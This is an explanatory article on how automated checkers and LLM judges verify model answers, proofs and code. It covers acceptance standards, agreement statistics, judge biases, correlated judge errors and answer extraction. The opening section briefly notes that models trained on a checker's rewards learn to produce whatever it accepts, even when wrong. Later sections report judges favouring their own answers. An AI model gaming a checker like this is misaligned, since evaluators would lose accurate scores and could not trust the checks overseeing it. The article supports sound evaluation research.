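# Semantic verification of language model outputs in reasoning and code

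## What a correctness check can and cannot tell you

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it write answers, proofs and computer programs. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and researchers use benchmarks to compare models. Few people can mark thousands of outputs by hand, so another program usually marks them, and that program makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of those mistakes. The mistakes distort scores, and they can do more damage in training, where many developers now reward a model each time the marking program accepts its output. The model then learns to produce whatever the program accepts, even when it is wrong.

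Semantic verification means judging whether an output means or does the right thing. Before any checking, someone has to write down what an output must satisfy to count as correct, which is called the acceptance standard. Official guidance also puts this step first. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the joint guidance of nine countries and the European Union, evaluators define precisely what they are measuring before they run anything. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US federal standards agency, NIST, opened to comment in January 2026, also begins with objectives.

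### Where form and meaning part

If the answer key to a geometry problem reads 90° and a model writes 0.5π, the same angle in radians, a program that compares characters will mark the answer wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this example alongside "3 hours" against "180 minutes". A person sees the match at once, but only by knowing that the quantity is an angle or a length of time, which the characters alone don't convey.

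A surface check looks only at the form of an output. Examples include comparing characters, counting shared words, testing for a required layout and trying to compile a program. A semantic check tests whether the output means or does what the task requires, whatever its form.

A program can also closely resemble the reference and still be wrong. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) studied decompilers, which translate machine code back into something closer to source code. A decompiler may misread `lea`, an instruction that computes a memory address, as an instruction to fetch the value stored at that address. The resulting program looks almost identical to the reference but returns the wrong value. The team generated 1,024 random programs, compiled them with heavy optimisation, had a language model translate them back, and ran the results. Of these, 919 compiled and 643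 gave the right output. The simplest version of BLEU, a word-overlap score common in studies of code translation, averaged 0.71 both for translations that worked and for those that failed. A variant that takes code structure into account did slightly better, averaging 0.80 for those that worked and 0.75 for those that failed.

Valid code can also get a low overlap score because it differs from the reference. In *EnvTrace* (2025), a test of code that controls synchrotron beamlines, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored over 80% when its code ran in simulation but around 50% on the structural variant of BLEU. The second score was lower because the model's valid solutions differed in style from the reference.

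A proof can reach a true conclusion through an invalid argument. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the step is nonsensical. Such errors are harder to spot in research mathematics. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) collected 21 proofs that experts had already settled as valid or invalid. A strong model, asked to check them in three ordinary ways, repeatedly accepted the same flawed proof under all three because it presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form.

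Whether the 16/64 answer counts as correct depends on what the examiner wanted. Most training setups aim for a correct final answer, which Gupta and Joshi remark "is already a choice." If the aim is valid reasoning instead, a right answer reached through a wrong step is an error that the checker missed.

### Which check supports which claim

Most automatic checks have two stages. An extractor pulls out the part to be judged, such as a final answer or a single claim, from a longer output. A checker then accepts or rejects it, often by comparing it with a reference, which is a known correct answer, proof or program. The checker may be a set of rules, a formal tool or a language model (called a judge). *Equivalence Match*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its model-training software, recommends keeping extraction and comparison separate, so that logs can record "no answer found" separately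 from "answer found, no match".

What an acceptance is worth depends on the kind of check behind it.

| Claim about the output | Checks that can support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| It is well formed | Parser, format validator, compiler | Whether the content is right |
| It matches a reference | Comparison rules, or a judge that sees the reference | Whether the reference is right, and whether other answers are right too |
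| It behaves correctly on the cases tried | Unit tests, simulation | Every case that nobody tried |
| It is correct as meant | Expert reading, or a formal proof plus a reading of the statement it proves; a judge's verdict is weaker evidence | Mistakes by whoever did the reading |

The claims get stronger down the table, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. An answer can be correct in meaning but fail on form, for example because the model didn't put it in the required box. A data record can also follow every rule of its format and still contain the wrong values.

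An answer that matches the reference is often correct, but the reference itself can be wrong. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) is a benchmark of medical physics calculations that uses code to compute its reference answers. A second implementation agreed with that code on 60,000 items, to within 1.3 parts in 10<sup>15</sup>. Nusrat points out that this agreement showed that the code correctly implemented the benchmark's written formulas, but could not show that the formulas followed the profession's own documents. After the test runs, Nusrat read the governing report on radiation shielding and found two points that the benchmark had misstated or left open. The four best models had nine answers marked wrong between them, and four of those answers had followed the report.

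Running a program gives a different kind of evidence, because the program does not have to resemble a reference answer. But running it covers only the chosen inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on another input. A model that searches an argument for flaws has a similar limit. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using such a critic in economic theory, notes that when a verifier fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts made did not refute it.

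Formal proof is the strongest correctness check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program whose core (the "kernel") checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. But Gupta and Joshi note that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or a judge still has to read both the formal statement and the original problem to determine whether they match.

For choosing among these methods, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, recommends using a single canonical form or an executable test directly when correctness can be defined that way. When valid responses differ in content and presentation, he recommends a judge with written criteria, and human review to calibrate the judge.

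### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker accepts or rejects an output, and the output is correct or wrong, so there are four possible results. In a hypothetical example, a checker goes through 100 outputs, of which 60 are correct.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | Correct acceptance: 54 | False acceptance: 4 |
| Checker rejects | False rejection: 6 | Correct rejection: 36 |

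*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives real examples of both errors. A strict rule-based checker rejected "f(x) = 2x" when the reference was "f(x) = 2x", because the model had put its answer in a box. o3, used as a judge, gave credit for sets that were only partly right.

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 54 of 58, or 93%. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. A checker can do well on one and less well on the other. The rule-based mathematics checkers that Huang and colleagues tested had precision above 99% but average recall of 86%, so their acceptances deserved far more trust than their rejections.

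Precision also depends on the share of outputs that are correct. If the same checker is given 100 outputs from a much weaker model, only 10 of them correct, it still accepts nine in ten correct outputs and one in ten wrong ones. That makes 9 of each, so precision falls to 50%. Nusrat found the same effect when models looked for errors in a colleague's calculations. If 1% of calculations in practice were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from weaker models that saw only the colleague's result would point to a real error.

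The usual statistical names for the two errors, "false positive" and "false negative", are ambiguous in this field, so "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are clearer. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a false negative is a valid proof that the verifier rejects. Sun uses the term for the opposite error, under the heading "False Negatives (Accepting Invalid Proofs)", and *Theorist Toolbox* follows Sun's usage. Neither usage is a mistake, because a "positive" can be an accepted proof if the checker's job is to confirm good proofs, or a detected flaw if its job is to find flaws. A reader who compares "false negative rates" from two papers may therefore be comparing how often one verifier rejects valid proofs with how often another accepts invalid ones.

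The table also depends on someone having sorted the outputs into its two columns correctly. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) re-examines cases where its verifier rejected a proof labeled "correct". For the strongest models, a large share of these apparent false rejections involved proofs with critical errors that the human annotators had missed.

### What an acceptance standard has to settle

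Without a standard, it isn't clear when a checker has erred. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave four mathematics checkers answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning. Xin counted a rejection as a defect only if the checker's stated scope included that form of answer. If the scope didn't include unpacking boxed answers, for example, Xin recorded the rejection of a boxed answer as an ambiguity in the specification.

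A correctness check must first settle which forms of an answer to permit, and two reasonable standards can disagree completely. In *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, an age given in months is wrong, so "216 months" gets no credit when the key says 18 years. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a grader that converts units before comparing answers and stores several accepted values where sign conventions differ. That grader would accept the "180 minutes" answer. Both rules are defensible for their subjects, provided the model can tell from the task which one applies.

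It is harder to decide how much numerical error to allow. The environmental science grader allows 5%. Nusrat allows between 0.5% and 2%, depending on the calculation. In one example, leaving out a correction factor changes the setting of a radiotherapy beam by 3.0%, so a 1% tolerance catches the omission but a 5% tolerance would miss it. A tolerance that works for small numbers can also fail for large ones. Xin found that a checker with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards.

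*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, has one of the fuller standards for judging answers. It sets a tolerance for each numerical question, requiring exact answers for counts up to 50 and allowing errors of roughly 1% for mid-sized quantities and roughly 5% for very large ones. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is accepted. Adding such ranges to the references raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4, with no change to the model.

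Their standard also covers answers that hedge. The judge ignores extra information unless it contradicts the reference, and a response that lists several candidates counts as "not attempted" unless it commits to one. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a judge instructed to mark an answer correct if any part of it aligned with the reference, so a string of guesses could pass. Two of the researchers marked 235 responses by the same rule and agreed with the judge on 90% and 86% of them. This is good evidence that the judge followed the rule, but it doesn't bear on whether the rule was a good one.

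Two competent analysts who process the same data in a different order will get slightly different counts. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, allows for this with a margin of 50 cells in a count of 1,374,915. When methods differ by more than a reasonable margin, the task has to specify which one to use. Nusrat's second implementation exposed five prompts that permitted more than one defensible method, and all five were rewritten before the benchmark was final.

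When checking a proof, the difficult question is what the writer may leave out. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports 13 errors by a proof checker. In ten, it accepted a solution that lacked an important step, and in two it rejected a sound argument for saying, in effect, "and likewise here". Sun's checker rejected a valid proof because the author had assumed a property that specialists in that area always assume. Requiring only that "the proof must be complete" doesn't settle any of these cases. The standard must also specify the intended reader, because a step that is routine for a specialist may be a gap in a student's exam.

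Some tasks remain ambiguous under any standard. Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources supported more than one answer. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), human annotators had instructions to flag unclear items for clarification instead of guessing. Removing questions takes less work, but it can bias a benchmark towards questions with clear answers. A clear target also seems to help the marker. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models and human markers agreed most on tasks that gave them something definite to look for.

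All of this should be in place before the results come in. Sebastian Raschka warns against adjusting the rules for ignoring case or spacing after seeing a model's mistakes, since each adjustment tends to favour the model under test. The *norregel* team tested its scorer on 49 awkward answer formats and 800 synthetic answers before running any model. The intergovernmental guidance is slightly less strict and lets evaluators refine their scoring criteria in light of early outputs, provided they document each change and keep the data for the final result separate.

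When research groups each set their own criteria for a correct answer, their scores are not comparable. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several papers on shortening models' reasoning that judge answers to the same kinds of problem by different and often incompatible criteria. The researchers behind this study had used exact matching, and they recomputed every accuracy curve with a shared semantic checker to see whether their conclusions depended on that choice.

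## Testing a judge against experts

A judge can apply even a clear acceptance standard badly. To check this, researchers ask experts to mark a sample of the same outputs by the same standard, then count the disagreements. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) made this comparison on 20 datasets. Agreement varied widely with the task, the property being judged and the expertise of the human markers, so a judge that does well on one dataset still needs testing on others.

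### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample should be drawn at random from the outputs the judge will grade, because hand-picked cases tend to be unusually clear or unusually tricky. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember long tasks, sampled 300 outputs, 50 from each part of the benchmark. At least two people labelled each output right or wrong, and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the final labels 92.67% of the time. All 300 outputs came from GPT-5.2, though, so the figure is weaker evidence about how the judge grades other models.

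Experts need to label outputs without seeing the judge's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people saw a system's assessment and then confirmed or changed it. They usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Labels collected that way would make almost any judge look accurate. Hiding which model wrote each answer also helps. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematical proofs, graders see "Answer A", "Answer B" and so on, shuffled differently for each grader. They see the models' names only after grading every answer to the question.

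Researchers should also freeze the judge's model and prompt before the comparison. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, did this before testing its judge on blinded human ratings. If researchers reword the prompt until the judge agrees with the labels, they will need a fresh set of labels to measure how good the judge is.

Some disagreements between experts never get settled. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three labels for each of 1,200 model responses, mostly to business and finance questions. The markers could choose "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure". All three gave the same definite answer for 54% of the responses. For another 14%, they reached no consensus or agreed only that they weren't sure. The team left those responses out, which is reasonable because there is no label to compare the judge with. The judge's measured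 agreement therefore doesn't cover such responses, though it will have to grade them in use.

### Counting agreement and errors

In a hypothetical test, experts find 80 of 100 sampled outputs correct. The judge accepts 76 of those 80 and 10 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

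The judge and the experts agree on 76 + 10 = 86 outputs, but a judge that accepted every output would agree with the experts on 80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the agreement goes beyond chance. Chance agreement is how often the two sides would agree if each kept its overall acceptance rate but gave its verdicts at random. The experts accept 80% of outputs and the judge accepts 86%, so both would accept 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8% of the time and both would reject 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 71.6%.

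kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) ≈ 0.51

For the judge that accepts everything, observed and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0.

The judge in this example accepts half of the wrong outputs, but readers can't tell that from its 86% agreement or its kappa of 0.51. A real judge with similar agreement had the opposite fault. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. False rejections made up 10.8% of all cases and false acceptances only 0.9%. The judge therefore rejected 15% of the correct answers but accepted just 3% of the wrong ones, and its kappa works out to about 0.74. The judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. These two error rates are more useful than overall agreement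 for interpreting a benchmark score, and researchers can also use them to correct the score.

These rates are reliable only if the sample contains enough wrong outputs. The hypothetical sample has only 20, so the judge's true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be from 30% to 70% (a 95% confidence interval). A sample of 500 outputs with the same proportions would narrow that range to between 40% and 60%.

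Agreement and kappa also depend on the model under test. Suppose a better model gets 95% of its outputs right, and the judge still accepts 95% of correct outputs and half of the wrong ones. Agreement rises to about 93% and kappa falls to 0.37, although the judge is the same. The judge's error rates may well change too, because a new model makes new kinds of mistakes. The judge therefore needs to be tested again whenever the models change.

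Skewed scores have the same effect on agreement between people. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained raters scored each of 5,364 model responses on several qualities. All three agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for any number of raters, averaged only 0.28.

### Graded scores

If an expert gives a proof 3 points, a judge that gives it 2 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives it 0. Ordinary kappa treats the two mistakes alike. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

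weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ w<sub>ij</sub> O<sub>ij</sub>) / (Σ w<sub>ij</sub> E<sub>ij</sub>), where w<sub>ij</sub> = (i − j)<sup>2</sup> / (k − 1)<sup>2</sup>

Here k is the number of grades on the scale. O<sub>ij</sub> is the share of outputs that the expert graded i and the judge graded j, and E<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each grade. In the following example, an expert and two judges grade ten answers from 0 to 3.

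| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each judge matches the expert on seven answers, and their ordinary kappas are close, at 0.61 for Judge A and 0.59 for Judge B. But Judge A is never off by more than one point, while Judge B's three mistakes are as large as the scale allows. Weighted kappa can be calculated from plain squared differences because the divisor (k − 1)<sup>2</sup> cancels. For Judge A, the squared differences average 0.3 per answer. Pairing every expert grade with every one of Judge A's grades, to represent chance, gives an average of 2.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3/2.5 = 0.88. For Judge B, the two averages are 2.7 and 2.9, so weighted kappa is 0.07.

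This measure works better for averages and rankings than for a pass mark. If only a 3 counts as a correct proof, a judge that scores 2s as 3s is accepting faulty proofs, but the measure gives each of those errors the smallest possible penalty.

### How far experts agree with each other

More than one mathematician graded the same answers on 18 of the *IMProofBench* questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgments. The graders gave the same mark for overall progress, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of pairs and came within one point in 89.6%. Kappa was 0.40. The graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each proof. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 70.4% on whether the proof contained a calculation error and 66.7% on whether it contained incorrect logic.

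These agreement rates limit what a test against experts can show. Suppose two experts make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question, and both have the same error rate whether the correct answer is yes or no. If they agree 66.7% of the time, each must be right about 79% of the time. A perfect judge of logic would then match either expert's marks only about 79% of the time, because the expert would be wrong the rest of the time. For the end result, the same calculation gives a limit of about 97%.

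The usual grading of *IMProofBench* may be more reliable than these percentages suggest. Schmitt and colleagues looked into the discrepancies and found that the second grader had sometimes marked a sound step as wrong because they didn't know that a theorem the model cited existed and applied. Each question's author usually does the grading and knows the literature better. The percentages are also rough, because the 144 pairs come from only 18 questions.

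Experts in other fields can agree fairly well when they have a clear standard to grade against. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), a benchmark built on Greek bar exams, two licensed lawyers graded 1,305 samples from 1 to 10 and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74. In *Beyond Case Law*, the two raters had the official answer and the relevant legal texts, and they reached a kappa of 0.88 on a simpler right-or-wrong decision.

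A common way to test a judge when experts disagree is to measure how well it matches the median of their ratings, then compare that figure with the agreement between individual experts. This favours the judge, because a median is steadier than one person's rating and therefore easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by also scoring each human rater against the median of the others. It reexamines three published tests in which judges rated code summaries, commit messages (notes explaining a change to a program) and the readability of code. The best judge from each original study fell below the human baseline overall.

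On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still appeared to beat people at rating whether the content was adequate, but a held-out human put in its place showed the same apparent advantage. The advantage came from how the items were chosen. Raters are bound to score badly on items selected because they disagreed about them, while a rater who had no part in the selection is not. Newer judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) gave no consistent gain over older ones and did not close the overall gap. Readability is more a matter of taste than correctness is, so the gap may differ in size when judges assess mathematics or whether a program works.

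### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that can't answer a question correctly has little basis for grading another answer to it. To measure this, Krumdick and colleagues recorded whether each judge had itself answered each question correctly. The judge graded one response at a time, with no reference, its own answer as the reference, or an expert's answer as the reference. The table gives its agreement with the experts (kappa) in each case.

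| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: expert reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own reference | Answered wrongly: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
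| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without an expert reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. An expert reference restored most of the agreement. With a reference, Qwen 2.5 7B beat the much larger GPT-4o without one on both groups of questions. Oddly, GPT-4o with a reference had a higher kappa on questions it had got wrong (0.81) than on those it had got right (0.59). This difference probably doesn't mean much, because the margins of error are wide and kappa shifts with the mix of right and wrong responses, which differs between the two groups.

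The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 when they were given expert references and 0.46 when they were given none. When the team edited the references to make them subtly wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, mostly because the judges rejected correct responses. Using a reference from another question lowered it only to 0.50. Faulty references are also common in practice. The team checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found 15 of them wrong or supported by invalid reasoning. References that GPT-4o wrote and experts then confirmed gave a kappa of 0.61, so having experts check a model's answer may work nearly as well as having them write one, and it is less work.

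All five judges date from 2024, and current models can answer many more of these questions. But a benchmark hard enough to separate the best current models consists largely of questions that some of them get wrong. A judge of similar ability will be unreliable on many of those questions unless it has a reference answer.

### Favouring its own and similar answers

Models tend to rate their own outputs highly, and this is partly justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, factual and coding questions with known answers, and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Harmful preference for their own wrong answers persisted mainly on questions the judge was bad at.

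This means the judge may simply be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on four earlier studies of self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, replaced that answer with a similarly bad one from another model, and compared how much of its vote the judge gave to each. The other model's answer often got nearly as much as the judge's own, which suggests that the judge was unsure rather than partial to itself. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In one reading test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave 30% of its vote to its own wrong answers and slightly more to other models' wrong answers. Some real bias remained. For example, on a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B gave its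 own inferior answers 43.5% of its vote, 22.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

The two papers differ on whether having the judge reason at length first helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit once they applied their control. Both could be right if reasoning mostly helps the judge work out the answer without changing any remaining favouritism.

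*Play Favorites* used human ratings to separate favouritism from quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted a regression that models a judge's score using the human score for the same response, the judge's general leniency, and separate bonuses for responses written by the judge itself and by other models in its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own responses. The bonuses were small, but roughly as large as the 0.02-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could change which of the two scored higher.

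Choosing a judge from a different company may therefore help, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers without reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the correlation reflects ability, since good models resemble good judges, but a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the smaller Qwen scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%.

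Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. Giving the judges a correct reference answer from an expert reduced both their errors and the difference between how often they accepted their own wrong answers and those of others.

### Wording, order and length

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on language models in finance, lists surface features that can sway a judge, including the wording of its prompt, the order of the responses, their length and how confident they sound. These effects vary a good deal between studies. When Krumdick and colleagues rephrased their grading prompt, the results barely changed. To guard against order effects, they ran every pairwise comparison twice with the responses swapped, and counted a tie if the judge's choice changed.

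*Play Favorites* found that judges gave longer responses higher scores, but this link effectively vanished once the team accounted for human scores. The judges were therefore not rewarding length more than people did. A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias unless experts have scored the same responses.

A judge can also give the same answer different marks. *SECQUE* (2025), a benchmark of financial analysis, ran one judge five times on each answer. The five marks matched in 85.5% of cases, and combining them improved agreement with people by up to 4%. The combined judge was good at recognising fully correct answers but weaker at telling partly correct ones from wrong ones. Combining repeated runs reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

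### Why a panel counts for less than its size

Using several different models as judges and taking a majority vote may not solve this. If nine judges are each right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, the majority should be right far more often than any one of them. But Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that mistakes are often not independent, because judges share training data, designs and prompts, and that the combined verdict can then be confidently wrong.

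Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a real panel had. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

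If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Nine judges therefore count as nine votes when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and on a second dataset the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about such sentences and the majority label isn't always the only reasonable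 one. The task is also quite different from checking mathematics or code. But a separate test in which judges chose the better of two responses gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes.

Better models may make the problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

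This weakens a check that many benchmarks rely on. *AMA-Bench* compared its judge with four others, found agreement as high as 92.8%, and took this as additional support for its rankings. The agreement does show that the results would change little with another of those judges, but all five could be making the same mistakes. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using a panel of judges from several model families when no human labels are available, which should at least dilute each family's favouritism. Kohli notes that earlier work favouring panels compared them with the average judge, which they do tend to beat. The best single judge can match or beat the panel, but identifying that judge requires expert labels.

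## Extracting and comparing final answers

Many benchmark questions have a short answer, such as a number, a formula, a name or the letter of a multiple-choice option. An extractor has to find this answer in the model's output, often at the end of several pages of reasoning. Most systems then convert it to a standard form (normalisation) before comparing it with the reference, and some use a judge if the comparison fails. This procedure checks only the final answer, so a right answer reached by wrong reasoning passes.

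### One response, stage by stage

Huang and colleagues give an example of a correct answer that a rule-based checker rejected. The question gives acute angles α and β with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and asks for β. The reference answer is π/4, and the model answered 45°. Suppose the model's response derives sin β = √2/2 and then ends with `\boxed{45^\circ}`. This is LaTeX, the notation models commonly use for mathematics, and many prompts ask for the final answer in such a box.

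1. The extractor searches for the last box and returns `45^\circ`. A cruder extractor might have returned √2/2, which also appears in the response, and turned a right answer into a wrong one.
2. The normaliser removes spaces and formatting commands. Suppose that it also drops the degree sign, which leaves 45.
3. The equivalence test turns both answers into mathematical expressions and subtracts one from the other. The difference between 45 and π/4 is about 44.2, not zero, so the rules reject the answer.
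4. The rejected answer goes to a judge. In the published example, a small DeepSeek model recognised both answers as angles, multiplied 45 by π/180 to get π/4, and accepted.

If the question had asked for radians, 45° might have been wrong under the acceptance standard. A judge given only the two answers can't take the requested unit into account. Huang and colleagues nevertheless left the question out of the prompt for judges that hadn't been trained to check answers, to prevent overthinking, but included it for judges that had.

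### Finding the answer

Most extractors look for patterns of characters, such as the words "answer is" followed by a capital letter. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five extraction rules on responses from five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. A response counted as wrong if the rule found no answer. The table shows what each rule returned for one response from Qwen3-32B.

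| Rule | What it looks for | What it returned |
|---|---|---|
| strict-match | An exact phrase, such as "answer is X" or "Answer: X" | Nothing |
| answer-is-correct | The same phrases and variants, such as "X is the answer" | An answer from the middle of the reasoning |
| instructed-format | A format that the prompt requested | The text of the chosen option instead of its letter |
| flexible-extract | An option letter near the end | The model's final answer |
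| last-extract | The last capital letter that stands alone | "C", a unit of measurement in the option's text |

The choice of rule also changed which model ranked first. Qwen3-8B scored higher than the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B under strict-match and flexible-extract, but Qwen3-14B scored highest under answer-is-correct and last-extract. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% under strict-match and 47.2% under flexible-extract. The responses were the same, so the whole difference came from extraction.

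Jo and colleagues suggest giving the model the question and its own response, adding "Answer:" at the end, and having it reply without further reasoning. On MMLU, this beat the best extraction rule for every model, by 1.2 to 5.0 points. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which the team took as a good sign, though a larger model needn't be better. Better evidence comes from the researchers' own reading of 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed. The new method matched the answer in the reasoning far more often.

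Part of the gain may come from the second request itself, which can produce an answer that the first response never reached, rather than from better extraction. The team cut off responses at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and 2.8% to 6.8% of them, depending on the model, ended before the reasoning had finished. Whoever sets the acceptance standard has to decide whether an unfinished response should get a second request.

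Extraction failures lower some models' scores far more than others'. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern found no answer in responses to multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the pattern failed on 3.6% of responses from Gemma 3 27B and 21.2% from Apertus 70B. It failed on only 4.9% from the smaller Apertus 8B, so counting failures as wrong answers would penalise the larger Apertus model more. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it failed on 97.6% of responses from EuroLLM 1.7B. A score based on the remaining 2.4% would be almost useless as a measure of the model's knowledge of science. Evaluators can easily spot these problems if they count "no answer found" separately in their logs, as NVIDIA's documentation recommends.

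### Comparing it with the reference

The simplest comparison normalises both answers and checks whether the characters match. Normalisation can make "1,000" match "1000", but each such equivalence needs its own rule. Symbolic comparison covers many more cases at once by converting each answer into a mathematical expression and using algebra software to test whether the two are equal. For example, it can match (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1 because their difference simplifies to zero.

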